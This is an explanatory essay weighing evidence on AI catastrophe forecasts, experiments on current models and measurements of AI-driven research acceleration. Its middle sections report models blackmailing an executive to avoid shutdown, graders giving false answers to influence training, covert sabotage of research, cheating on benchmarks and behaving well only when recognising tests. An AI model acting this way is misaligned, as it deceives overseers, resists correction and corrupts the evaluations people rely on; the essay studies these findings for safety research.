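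Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report shows how a careful forecast can go wrong. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, partly by comparison with the brain, and when somebody could afford it. The writer Scott Alexander, quoted in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, says that her estimates of spending and the price of computation held up well. But she assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, her rate compounds to a less than fourfold improvement, and the actual rate to a 243-fold one. Her figure came mainly from a paper about an image-recognition task on which researchers had already made the easy improvements.

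The forecast date was too late mainly because of this one number, which Cotra had said she was least sure about. Even so, her report is the best argument for detailed forecasts, because its critics can identify the assumption that failed. Nobody could do that for Minsky's prediction when a generation passed without human-level AI.

### Numbers that nobody can score yet

Unlike the predictions above, which people could check, estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity by 2100 have no track record. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that these probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's chance of hitting the Earth from an accepted theory. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither past cases nor an accepted theory,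 so they must rely on personal judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason to think anyone's judgment is reliable here.

They also doubt that a good forecasting record helps, because people earn such records on fairly ordinary events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 38 independent disasters a 1% chance, another gives each of them 0.1%, and none of them happens. The result favours the lower estimate by a ratio of only 1.4 to 1, although the two estimates differ by a factor of ten. Telling the forecasters apart with any confidence would take hundreds of such questions.

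In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) proposes separating ignorance from chance. If you have seen only three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank, you might reasonably put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3, the share among those sides. But only one of the six sides is certain to have a star, so what he calls your Belief is 1/6. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so the Plausibility is 4/6, and the difference between the two is your ignorance.

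An expert who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe may have nearly complete evidence that points to one chance in four. Or the expert may have very slight evidence for catastrophe and three times as much against it, and know almost nothing about the rest. Lohn shows that a sceptic at 0.1% and a worried expert at 25% could agree on how much evidence there is for catastrophe, and disagree only about how much there is against it and how much is unknown.

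His method creates a new difficulty in combining experts' opinions. Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If they represent confidence that there will be no catastrophe, a standard rule gives about 4%. Lohn admits that the available rules can give strange and varied results, and that Belief and Plausibility are also attempts "to quantify the unknowable". They are also harder to score, because an expert with a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7% has described their ignorance honestly but ruled out almost nothing. Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, and also to ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

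The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that decisions need some estimate, even if nobody writes it down. A government that spends nothing on preventing a catastrophe acts as if the risk were too small to justify the cost. On a simple calculation of expected costs, a measure that would halve the risk is worthwhile if it costs less than half the probability of catastrophe multiplied by the loss. If it costs less than a two-thousandth of the loss, even someone who puts the risk at 0.1% should support it. If it costs a fiftieth of the loss, the risk has to be above 4% for the measure to be worthwhile.

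So Narayanan and Kapoor are right to prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, and a rough number is enough to identify the cheap ones. Their objection is strongest against using these numbers to justify expensive measures, such as a long halt to AI development. But it applies equally to rejecting such measures because the risk is supposedly 0.1%. The choice depends on whether the risk is above or below 4%, and governments can't yet use forecasters' records to decide whom to believe about that.

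## What experiments on current AI models show

Nobody can experiment on a superintelligence, but the catastrophe claim relies on a theory of how training shapes an AI's aims, and that theory should imply something about today's models. To apply findings about these models to a superintelligence, we have to assume that whatever makes them misbehave will still operate in a much more capable system.

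Because of that assumption, why a model behaves badly matters more than how often it does. We learn little about future systems from a model that lies because its prompt contained something close to an instruction to lie, but if it lies because training gave it a goal that lying helps it achieve, greater ability could make the problem worse.

### Blackmail in an invented company

In 2025, Anthropic tested models from several companies in fictional workplaces. In the best-known scenario, the model handles a company's email and has a goal, such as serving American interests. It learns that the company's new direction conflicts with this goal, and that an executive who is about to shut it down is having an affair. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1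 in 79%.

These percentages don't show how often models would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. The researchers, quoted in Fortune, wrote that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", and that real jobs usually offer other options. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* describes a repeat of the experiment on smaller models. One of them, Ministral 8B, raised the possibility of blackmail in 99 of 100 runs. It used blackmail in 18 of those and sent a polite email in the other 81.

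*Teaching Claude Why*, a later Anthropic study (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), considered three explanations for this behaviour: training had accidentally rewarded it, it had spread from training in other skills, or the safety training had a gap. The study attributes the behaviour mainly to the gap. Safety training for Claude 4 consisted almost entirely of chat, so when the model had to act on its own, it fell back on what it had learned from human writing, including science fiction about dangerous AIs.

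Their evidence for this is fairly good. In a related scenario, the AI misbehaved more when they gave it a name other than Claude, as if it had stepped out of the character that safety training had taught it. They also trained experimental models on documents about how Claude should behave and on stories about well-behaved AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Their evidence against the other two explanations is weaker. Misbehaviour declined during further training, but they had picked training tasks meant to reduce harm, so they could not tell whether training in, say, programming would increase it.

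In one run, a model reasoned that its goal was to serve American interests, that it could not do so after a shutdown, and that it therefore had to prevent the shutdown. The theory of instrumental convergence predicts this reasoning. But the model may also have been continuing a familiar kind of story, since many AIs in human writing reason this way. If the blackmail comes from reasoning about means and ends, it should get worse as models get better at such reasoning, unless training counteracts it. Training on different stories should reduce the blackmail if it comes from science fiction, and it did. This does not settle the question, because the new stories may also have taught the models to weigh ethics against their goals.

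### Bad code, bad character

Developers often adapt a finished model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a small set of examples. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code also made it behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It seems to support Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that what training produces has no simple, predictable relationship to what developers intend.

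*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the same effect after training on incorrect answers in many other fields, and offers an explanation. The researchers found patterns of activity inside the models that correspond to character types, including one they called a "toxic persona". Training on bad answers strengthened these patterns. The researchers could push a model towards or away from misbehaviour by changing the patterns directly. They could also reverse the effect by fine-tuning the model on a little harmless data, even if the data had nothing to do with ethics.

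Later experiments with control groups have given mixed support to this explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarises work by Drake and Eberstadt, who blocked one such pattern throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, but only to 4.4% when they blocked a random pattern of the same size, so the drop depended on which pattern they blocked. In another set-up, however, pushing a model away from the bad character during training raised the rate from about 24% to about 51%, while a random push lowered it. That surprising result comes from a single training run of each kind on one fairly small model.

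Emergent misalignment may also be more predictable than it first appeared. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that it is broad but uneven, so a model may answer one question badly and another well. They could predict some of this variation from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. The toxic persona pattern also sometimes signalled misalignment before it showed up in the model's answers. If such forecasts steadily improve, Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about unpredictability should weaken somewhat, at least for models like today's.

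### Alien or human?

Yudkowsky and Soares regard misbehaviour of this sort as a sign that AIs have alien drives, which only mostly coincide with being helpful. Their online supplement to the book lists six kinds of evidence:

- Claude Opus 4 blackmailing and scheming.
- Several models choosing to let a person die to preserve themselves, in a scenario that Anthropic invented.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating on coding tasks.
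- xAI's Grok making antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT becoming extremely sycophantic after an update.
- Chatbots driving users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this behaviour is distinctly human. Hitler was a real person, and people also blackmail, cheat and flatter each other. They add that the behaviour is rare, since most chatbots, like most people, are not wildly antisemitic. They argue that these examples support a theory of human drives better than one of alien drives.

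Models learn by imitating human writing, so their misbehaviour will probably resemble human behaviour whatever drives it. The resemblance is therefore weaker evidence of human-like motives than it seems, but Yudkowsky and Soares also can't treat the same behaviour as strong evidence of alien motives.

A useful test would need a case where the two theories predict different things. Researchers could take a model that misbehaves, write down which human type it resembles, such as a flatterer or a fanatic, and ask people to use that description to predict how the model will act in situations unlike any in its training. If the predictions are accurate, Barnett and colleagues are probably right about that model. If the model keeps departing from the human type in the same odd direction, Yudkowsky and Soares are probably right. Some of the situations should give the model unusual freedom, since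 that is where Yudkowsky and Soares expect the difference to appear.

Existing experiments offer some evidence for each side. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the origin of the bad characters and found stories about villains and domination, which fits the human theory. But fine-tuning models on those documents did not reliably make them misbehave, while fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did.

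In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model produce sequences of numbers, then removed any sequence containing a number with sinister associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned. People don't become malicious from reading lists of harmless numbers, so these models acquire traits differently from us, though the traits themselves may still be human ones.

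Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that models behave very strangely on inputs designed to confuse them, and they take this as a guide to how a smarter AI would act in unfamiliar situations. Barnett and colleagues answer that nobody will choose a superintelligence's inputs to confuse it. That is a reasonable answer about deliberate attacks, but a superintelligence would still meet many situations its training did not cover.

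Even if an AI's drives are human, they may not be safe. Barnett and colleagues argue that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans, as Yudkowsky and Soares apparently would, should also accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to humans. But human morality varies a great deal, and they themselves give Hitler as an example. So the reassurance in their argument depends mostly on bad behaviour being rare. It is rare in ordinary chat but was very common in Anthropic's scenario, and nobody knows which better predicts how a system with real power would behave.

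The same disagreement arises over real events. After a volunteer maintainer of a popular programming library rejected an AI agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. Anthropic's researchers call this a warning sign, while someone who shares the Mechanize founders' view would see a rare incident in which the agent reacted as people ordinarily do.

### Lessons from the apes

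In the 1960s and 1970s, several psychologists believed they had taught apes to use language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Herb Terrace hoped that his own chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for wild relatives. But when he recorded and analysed every exchange between Nim and the trainers, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim had mostly learned that he would get food if he kept signing, and his longest "sentence" was 16 signs repeatedly asking for an orange.

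Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, argue that research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, is repeating these mistakes. They work at the UK government's AI Security Institute and want better evidence because they take the danger seriously. They complain that researchers rely on anecdotes, often don't use control conditions, don't say clearly what would count as scheming, and describe results as if models had human beliefs and desires.

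In a famous anecdote, GPT-4 deceived a worker on TaskRabbit to get past a test for robots. People who repeat it seldom mention that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. In another study, researchers reported that models cheated at chess. Summerfield and colleagues accept this for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. But the study also counted unexpected moves as cheating, and these might have been bad moves.

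In many experiments, researchers give a model two conflicting instructions, such as to finish a task at all costs and to shut itself down. The model sometimes keeps working, and the researchers report that it resists shutdown. But a model told to recommend one dessert, and then told that another was better, might waver in the same way, and nobody would be alarmed. Running both versions would show whether models treat shutdown differently from other conflicting instructions.

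Summerfield and colleagues also consider the possible reply that a single example matters when a single failure could be disastrous. They answer that a tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out may be cheating or mistaken, and that we could tell which only from a repeated pattern. This is right about motives, but one well-documented case is still enough to refute the claim that models never do such things.

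Another reply is that the stakes are so high that we should accept weaker evidence. Summerfield and colleagues object that how likely something is does not depend on how bad it would be. This is true, but high stakes can still justify precautions on weak evidence, just as people keep smoke alarms that sometimes go off when there is no fire. The stakes do not justify reporting weak evidence as proof of danger. Summerfield and colleagues concede that models improve so quickly that researchers may sometimes have to publish before they have run every control.

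Optimists also rely on uncontrolled observations. Barnett and colleagues point out that users hardly ever catch an AI plotting. How reassuring this is depends on how often users would catch an AI that was plotting, which nobody has measured.

### Changing one sentence

A newer experiment from Anthropic and several other organisations addresses many of these criticisms. Companies increasingly use models to grade the behaviour of other models, and may use the grades in training. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, had models grade 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused, on ethical grounds, to follow an order such as helping with mass surveillance. The grader only had to say whether Claude had complied, and the right answer was always no.

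The researchers then varied one sentence. The standard version told the grader that developers would use "non-compliant" transcripts to discourage similar behaviour in future models. The reversed version said they would use the "compliant" ones for this. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong answer in 74% of cases with the standard version and 3% with the reversed one. For Claude Mythos Preview, the figures were 86% with the standard version, 17% with the reversed one and 28% without the sentence.

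A grader that was merely confused by the question should do equally badly in both versions. No one had told the models to protect refusals, either. Even when the researchers added an option to decline, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong answer in about 17% of standard cases. This is good evidence that some models will give false answers to influence training, which is misalignment even if the aim is admirable. Models from other companies did this much less. But the researchers had chosen subjects that Claude models care about, so we can't conclude that the others are more honest in general.

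A clearer definition of "compliant" reduced Mythos Preview's errors from 86% to 7%, but the model then usually gave no valid answer. The experiment also shows how hard the alien-or-human dispute is to settle. Barnett and colleagues could compare the grader to a conscientious employee who fudges a form to prevent an injustice. Yudkowsky and Soares could point out that a company tried to teach a model ethics and the resulting model falsifies records.

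### When a model recognises a test

A model that can recognise tests could behave well only during them, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Suppose a model with good aims passes a test 95% of the time, and a model with bad aims passes 30% of the time when it believes the situation is real. The model with good aims is then about three times as likely to pass. But if the model with bad aims recognises nine tests out of ten and always behaves well in those, it passes 93% of the time, and a pass is almost no evidence of good aims.

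Summerfield and colleagues are wary of the claim that models already know when they are being tested. In one study, models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real conversations. The researchers compare this ability to that of a program that can sort indoor photographs from outdoor ones, which doesn't mean it knows whether its own computer is indoors.

A more direct test is to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. Lynch and colleagues report that when Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test, its blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%. Some of its good behaviour therefore probably depended on recognising the test, though the suppression may also have affected the model in other ways.

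Recognising a test might also make a model behave worse, if it treats the scenario as fiction. In one test set in a fictional AI laboratory, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with research it objected to in 11 of 20 runs. Of the 11 other models, only one did anything covert, and only once. Gemini also remarked most often that the situation might be a test, in 12 of its 20 runs. But it interfered about as often in the runs where it didn't, so it is unclear whether the two are connected. Evaluators therefore need to ask whether a model thought the situation was real both when it misbehaves and when it behaves well.

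### Can developers repair the failures?

Anthropic's work on blackmail is evidence both for Barnett and colleagues' view that developers can fix problems as they find them and for Yudkowsky's suspicion that patches only hide those problems.

Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on thousands of examples in which an AI resists temptations similar to those in the tests. This reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations in which an AI advises a user facing a moral dilemma produced the same improvement, although the conversations did not resemble the tests.

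Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on imitations of the tests, hardly ever blackmailed anyone. But in situations very different from those imitations, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received the broader training. A developer who looked only at the blackmail test would have thought the two models about equally safe. Yudkowsky's worry was therefore justified for the narrow training, but the broader training carried over to new situations much better than he might have expected.

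In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking, in small models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them for up to 48 hours. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that significantly damaged the small model's general abilities.

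For each of the ten failures, the best method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But in two runs on sycophancy, the agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one.

The agents also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, taking 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while each human had up to eight hours to develop an idea and no chance to revise it. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 raised that model's safety score to 65%, while the version Anthropic released after full training scored 72%.

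People who accept the catastrophe claim have several reasons to doubt that this will work on far more capable systems. The agents needed a test for each failure, and there is no test for a failure that nobody has thought of. Each attempt took about half an hour, but some dangerous behaviour may only appear when an AI works on its own for days. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of their 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model hoping for a luckier score. Chen and colleagues caught these attempts but note that the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

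*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that automated research could fail even if the AI doing it had no bad intentions. Much safety research involves judgments that are hard to check, so the results could look convincing and still contain errors that neither people nor AIs notice. Developers would then release a dangerous system believing it was safe. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the first attempt, the developers would have no chance to correct the mistake.

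Kutasov and colleagues are encouraged by their results, but they have no systematic evidence about how well their methods work as models grow, and they describe aligning a superintelligence as an unsolved problem. Researchers could measure part of the difficulty by planting hidden faults in models and checking whether human or automated teams find and remove them. If the teams kept succeeding as the models became more capable, the case for gradual repair would be much stronger. If the teams began to miss faults while reporting that the models were sound, they would be showing the false confidence that proponents of the catastrophe claim fear.

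## What measurements of AI progress show

If an intelligence explosion had begun, AI capability would be growing faster and faster. Capability curves alone can't show whether this is happening, because growth equations that later diverge widely fit the first year or so about equally well. But researchers also measure how much AI contributes to AI research and how much finished work people produce with AI.

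The explosion claim has two main rivals. One is that progress is fast but steady, and depends on companies buying more chips and hiring more researchers. The other is that bottlenecks outside the laboratories, such as safety checks and slow-moving organisations, determine how much AI changes and how soon. The three theories lead us to expect different data:

| | Intelligence explosion | Fast, steady progress | Outside bottlenecks |
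|---|---|---|---|
| Capability on tests | Doubles in less and less time | Doubles in about the same time | Could grow at any pace |
| AI's help with AI research | More than makes up for problems getting harder | At most makes up for it | Could be large or small |
| If spending on chips and staff stopped growing | Progress still speeds up | Progress slows | Little change in how fast people adopt AI |
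| Finished work outside AI companies | May lag, then jumps | Rises with capability | Falls further and further behind capability |

The bottleneck theory can be true alongside either of the others, at least for a while.

### Why better models might change little

The bottleneck theory comes from Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton critics of catastrophe probabilities. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation of their joint work, Narayanan describes four stages of a technology's progress: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, early users try them, and whole organisations adapt. Each stage needs its own measure. Benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models, cover only the first. AI can pass the bar exam, for example, but lawyers don't answer exam questions in their daily work. For the other stages, he suggests studies of how much a product helps people, surveys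 of use, and economic statistics.

Each stage also has its own limit on how fast it can go. A model that usually gets something right may impress researchers and still be too unreliable to sell. Self-driving cars took two decades because companies couldn't safely let them learn on public roads any faster. Even when a product works, people take time to adopt it. About 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but only for between 0.5% and 3.5% of all working hours. Narayanan expects the transformation to take decades.

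The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the keenest users will determine how fast AI is adopted. Hospitals may take years to approve an AI tool for detecting sepsis, but 76% of doctors in one study were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. The paper also disputes that self-driving cars show how slowly machines must learn. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the twenty years spent on self-driving cars may only show that earlier AI needed far too much data. This is a good reason to think AI could learn faster, but it doesn't show when that will happen.

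Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with the AI Futures Project about how far AI can surpass people. They think humans are already close to the best possible performance at most tasks, though not at chess. They predict, for example, that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting elections. The AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit to be exactly at the human level, since superforecasters beat earlier pundits.

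The AI Futures Project's main reply is that slow adoption by hospitals wouldn't prevent an intelligence explosion, because it would happen inside AI companies, which adopt their own models immediately and face little regulation. Slow economic growth therefore wouldn't refute its forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor write that their argument holds however fast AI methods improve, because benefits and harms come from using AI, so rapid progress on benchmarks wouldn't refute them. The two sides do disagree about AI research, where Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's role to grow gradually, with researchers crowding around fashionable ideas, and the AI Futures Project expects each improvement in AI to speed up the next.

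### How long a task can AI complete?

The best-known measure of capability comes from Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) describes how it works. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the results:

odds of success = (H / t)ᵇ

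Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and b measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. H is the model's time horizon, the task length at which its odds of success are even. If H is eight hours and b is 1, the model has odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance, of completing a task that takes a person two hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that METR reads both its 50% and its 80% horizons off one such curve. Both horizons refer to the human's working time, so an AI with an eight-hour horizon may finish an eight-hour task in minutes.

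*METR Time Horizons* reports that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards. It suggests that part of this increase may have been temporary, because companies had begun to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, and could not keep raising its share of their budgets forever. METR's own figures in January 2026 implied that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, while later estimates put the doubling time at about four months.

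In November, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months, and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. A doubling every 3.6 months is again tenfold growth a year, which is very fast, but the doubling time doesn't seem to be getting shorter. This favours steady progress over an explosion.

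That conclusion depends on the latest measurements, which METR has repeatedly warned about. To place a model on the curve, testers need some tasks the model can't do. The January version of the test had only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and in May METR said that measurements of horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then.

Cheating is another problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such cases. Suppose a model passes 60 out of 100 tasks but cheats on 15 of those 60. Its success rate is 60% if the cheating counts as success, 45% if it counts as failure, and 53% if METR drops those 15 tasks.

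The new, longer tasks should help with the first problem. METR also added tasks that require judgment, and the models did much worse on these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. This is some evidence for bottlenecks in research. To improve AI by itself, a system has to decide which experiments are worth running, and companies can't easily train that skill by trial and error because nobody can check the answers automatically.

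### What counts as speeding up?

The research organisation Epoch AI tries to avoid relying on one kind of task. Its Capabilities Index combines 37 benchmarks, as Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Epoch assigns each model a capability score, and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness, choosing the values that best fit all the known results. An old model tested only on easy benchmarks can then be compared on the same scale with a new one tested on hard benchmarks, as long as some models in between were tested on both.

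Epoch thinks scores began rising faster in early 2024, and estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. Naam reports that five points correspond to roughly one doubling of the 80% time horizon among the models METR has tested. At 14 points a year, the horizon should therefore double every 4.3 months, so the two measures show a fairly similar pace.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI, including these two scales, has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement, just as a degree Celsius always stands for the same change in temperature. We can usually say that one model is better than another, but not how much better. Suppose four models released a year apart have time horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. Progress is accelerating if we measure it in hours, because the yearly gains are 1, 2 and 4, but steady if we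 measure it in doublings, because there is one each year.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. For the models, tasks that take people half an hour were only slightly harder than tasks that take two minutes. Beyond half an hour, difficulty rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If so, the steady doubling of recent years required larger gains in ability than the same doubling did when horizons were only a few minutes long. A straight line on METR's graph of time horizons is then weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than it looks, though this doesn't establish that one is happening.

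### One test from 0.5% to 62.7%

Scores on individual benchmarks can rise much more sharply. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts an AI into unfamiliar environments, all of which humans can solve. When the foundation released it in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September. These scores are comparable because they use the foundation's standard harness, the software through which a model takes the test. With a different harness that used features designed by OpenAI, Astra scored 99.9% on the same day.

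The rise in scores seems to accelerate sharply when measured in percentage points, but most of that acceleration disappears when it is measured in odds of success. The score rose by about 7 points a month up to July and about 24 a month afterwards. The odds roughly tripled each month in both periods, going from 1 to 199 in March to about 1 to 2.3 in July and 1.7 to 1 in September. The two measures differ because test scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve even when the underlying ability improves steadily, changing little while a model fails or passes almost everything. Three results from two companies are too few to establish a trend, but they show why a leap on one benchmark is compatible with an intelligence explosion, steady progress or progress limited by outside bottlenecks.

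As models finish one test, researchers write harder ones. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx, which gives AI agents long, realistic jobs in 11 fields and up to eight hours for each. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of them, and that every model scored zero in law. Safety filters lowered the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra by refusing some requests. The speed at which GDPx scores rise will be more informative than the first results, which don't prove that AI can't do real work. A score of 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 looked just as discouraging in March.

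### AI that works on AI

The crucial measurements for the explosion claim are of AI's effect on AI research. Anthropic rates how much of this research its model Claude "leads" under human supervision. By Anthropic's own index, the share rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

This may be how recursive self-improvement begins, but it also fits the other two theories. The index measures who leads the work, so Claude could lead a quarter of it by taking the easiest quarter. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that pick the low apples first. By this analogy, agents may soon do most of the work, but people will still have to do the hardest parts. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings.

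Anthropic has been more cautious about the overall pace. In its August risk report, it said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR saw a private version of the report, which gave a best estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a safety report that accompanied the model, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of pace attributable to AI. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi, the card put the speed-up at 1.5 or more.

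METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, and published its findings in November. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the strongest evidence so far that AI has sped up AI progress. The central result, reported in the Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on the company's version of Epoch's index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. It thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, with a rough estimate of 80%, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

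If progress were steady, we would expect a figure near 1, so 1.9 counts against that theory, at least for Anthropic, though it may not describe the whole field. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR got 1.4 when it included every developer's models, and between 1.1 and 2.9 when it analysed the Anthropic data in other reasonable ways. Naam thinks much of the public acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seemed to explain a lot of the acceleration.

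OpenAI's numbers look much steadier. A Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that progress on OpenAI's internal version of Epoch's index has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is only about 17% above Epoch's 14 points a year, and the two figures cover different periods. OpenAI's researchers also said that people still came up with most of the key ideas behind its latest models.

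Even a true doubling of pace wouldn't show that an explosion had started, because AI assistance might double the speed of research once and then add little further speed. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times during the assessment.

### The companies hold the data

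Nearly all these figures come from companies measuring themselves, and those companies have incentives to find both more and less progress. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it stood to benefit from showing impressive progress. But its safety policy has an early-warning threshold for automated research, which gave it a reason not to find that the acceleration was too great. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed that threshold.

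METR's visit improved on this, but outsiders can't check its conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. This could well be true, though it is also a convenient reason for Anthropic to give. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt METR can hold Anthropic to account while it depends on the company for access. The results also depend partly on unreleased models. Zvi says people who looked only at the public ones could still argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from a single jump.

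Employees' impressions are the least reliable evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff thought its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR regarded as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample and wording, and noted that people are bad at judging productivity gains. Even a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may just spend more of the day waiting for experiments to finish.

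### Can the feedback sustain itself?

Whether the acceleration can continue depends on how strongly each improvement in AI helps to produce the next. In 2025 Eth and Davidson, in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), argued from the available data that full automation of AI research could produce enough feedback to outrun diminishing returns. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out the condition more carefully. They ask when progress would keep accelerating even if the supply of researchers and computing power stopped growing. This happens if

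direct feedback + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on research) > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. Direct feedback measures how much today's algorithms make it easier or harder to find better ones. In most industries it is well below 1, because good ideas get harder to find. The product in brackets represents the new loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms.

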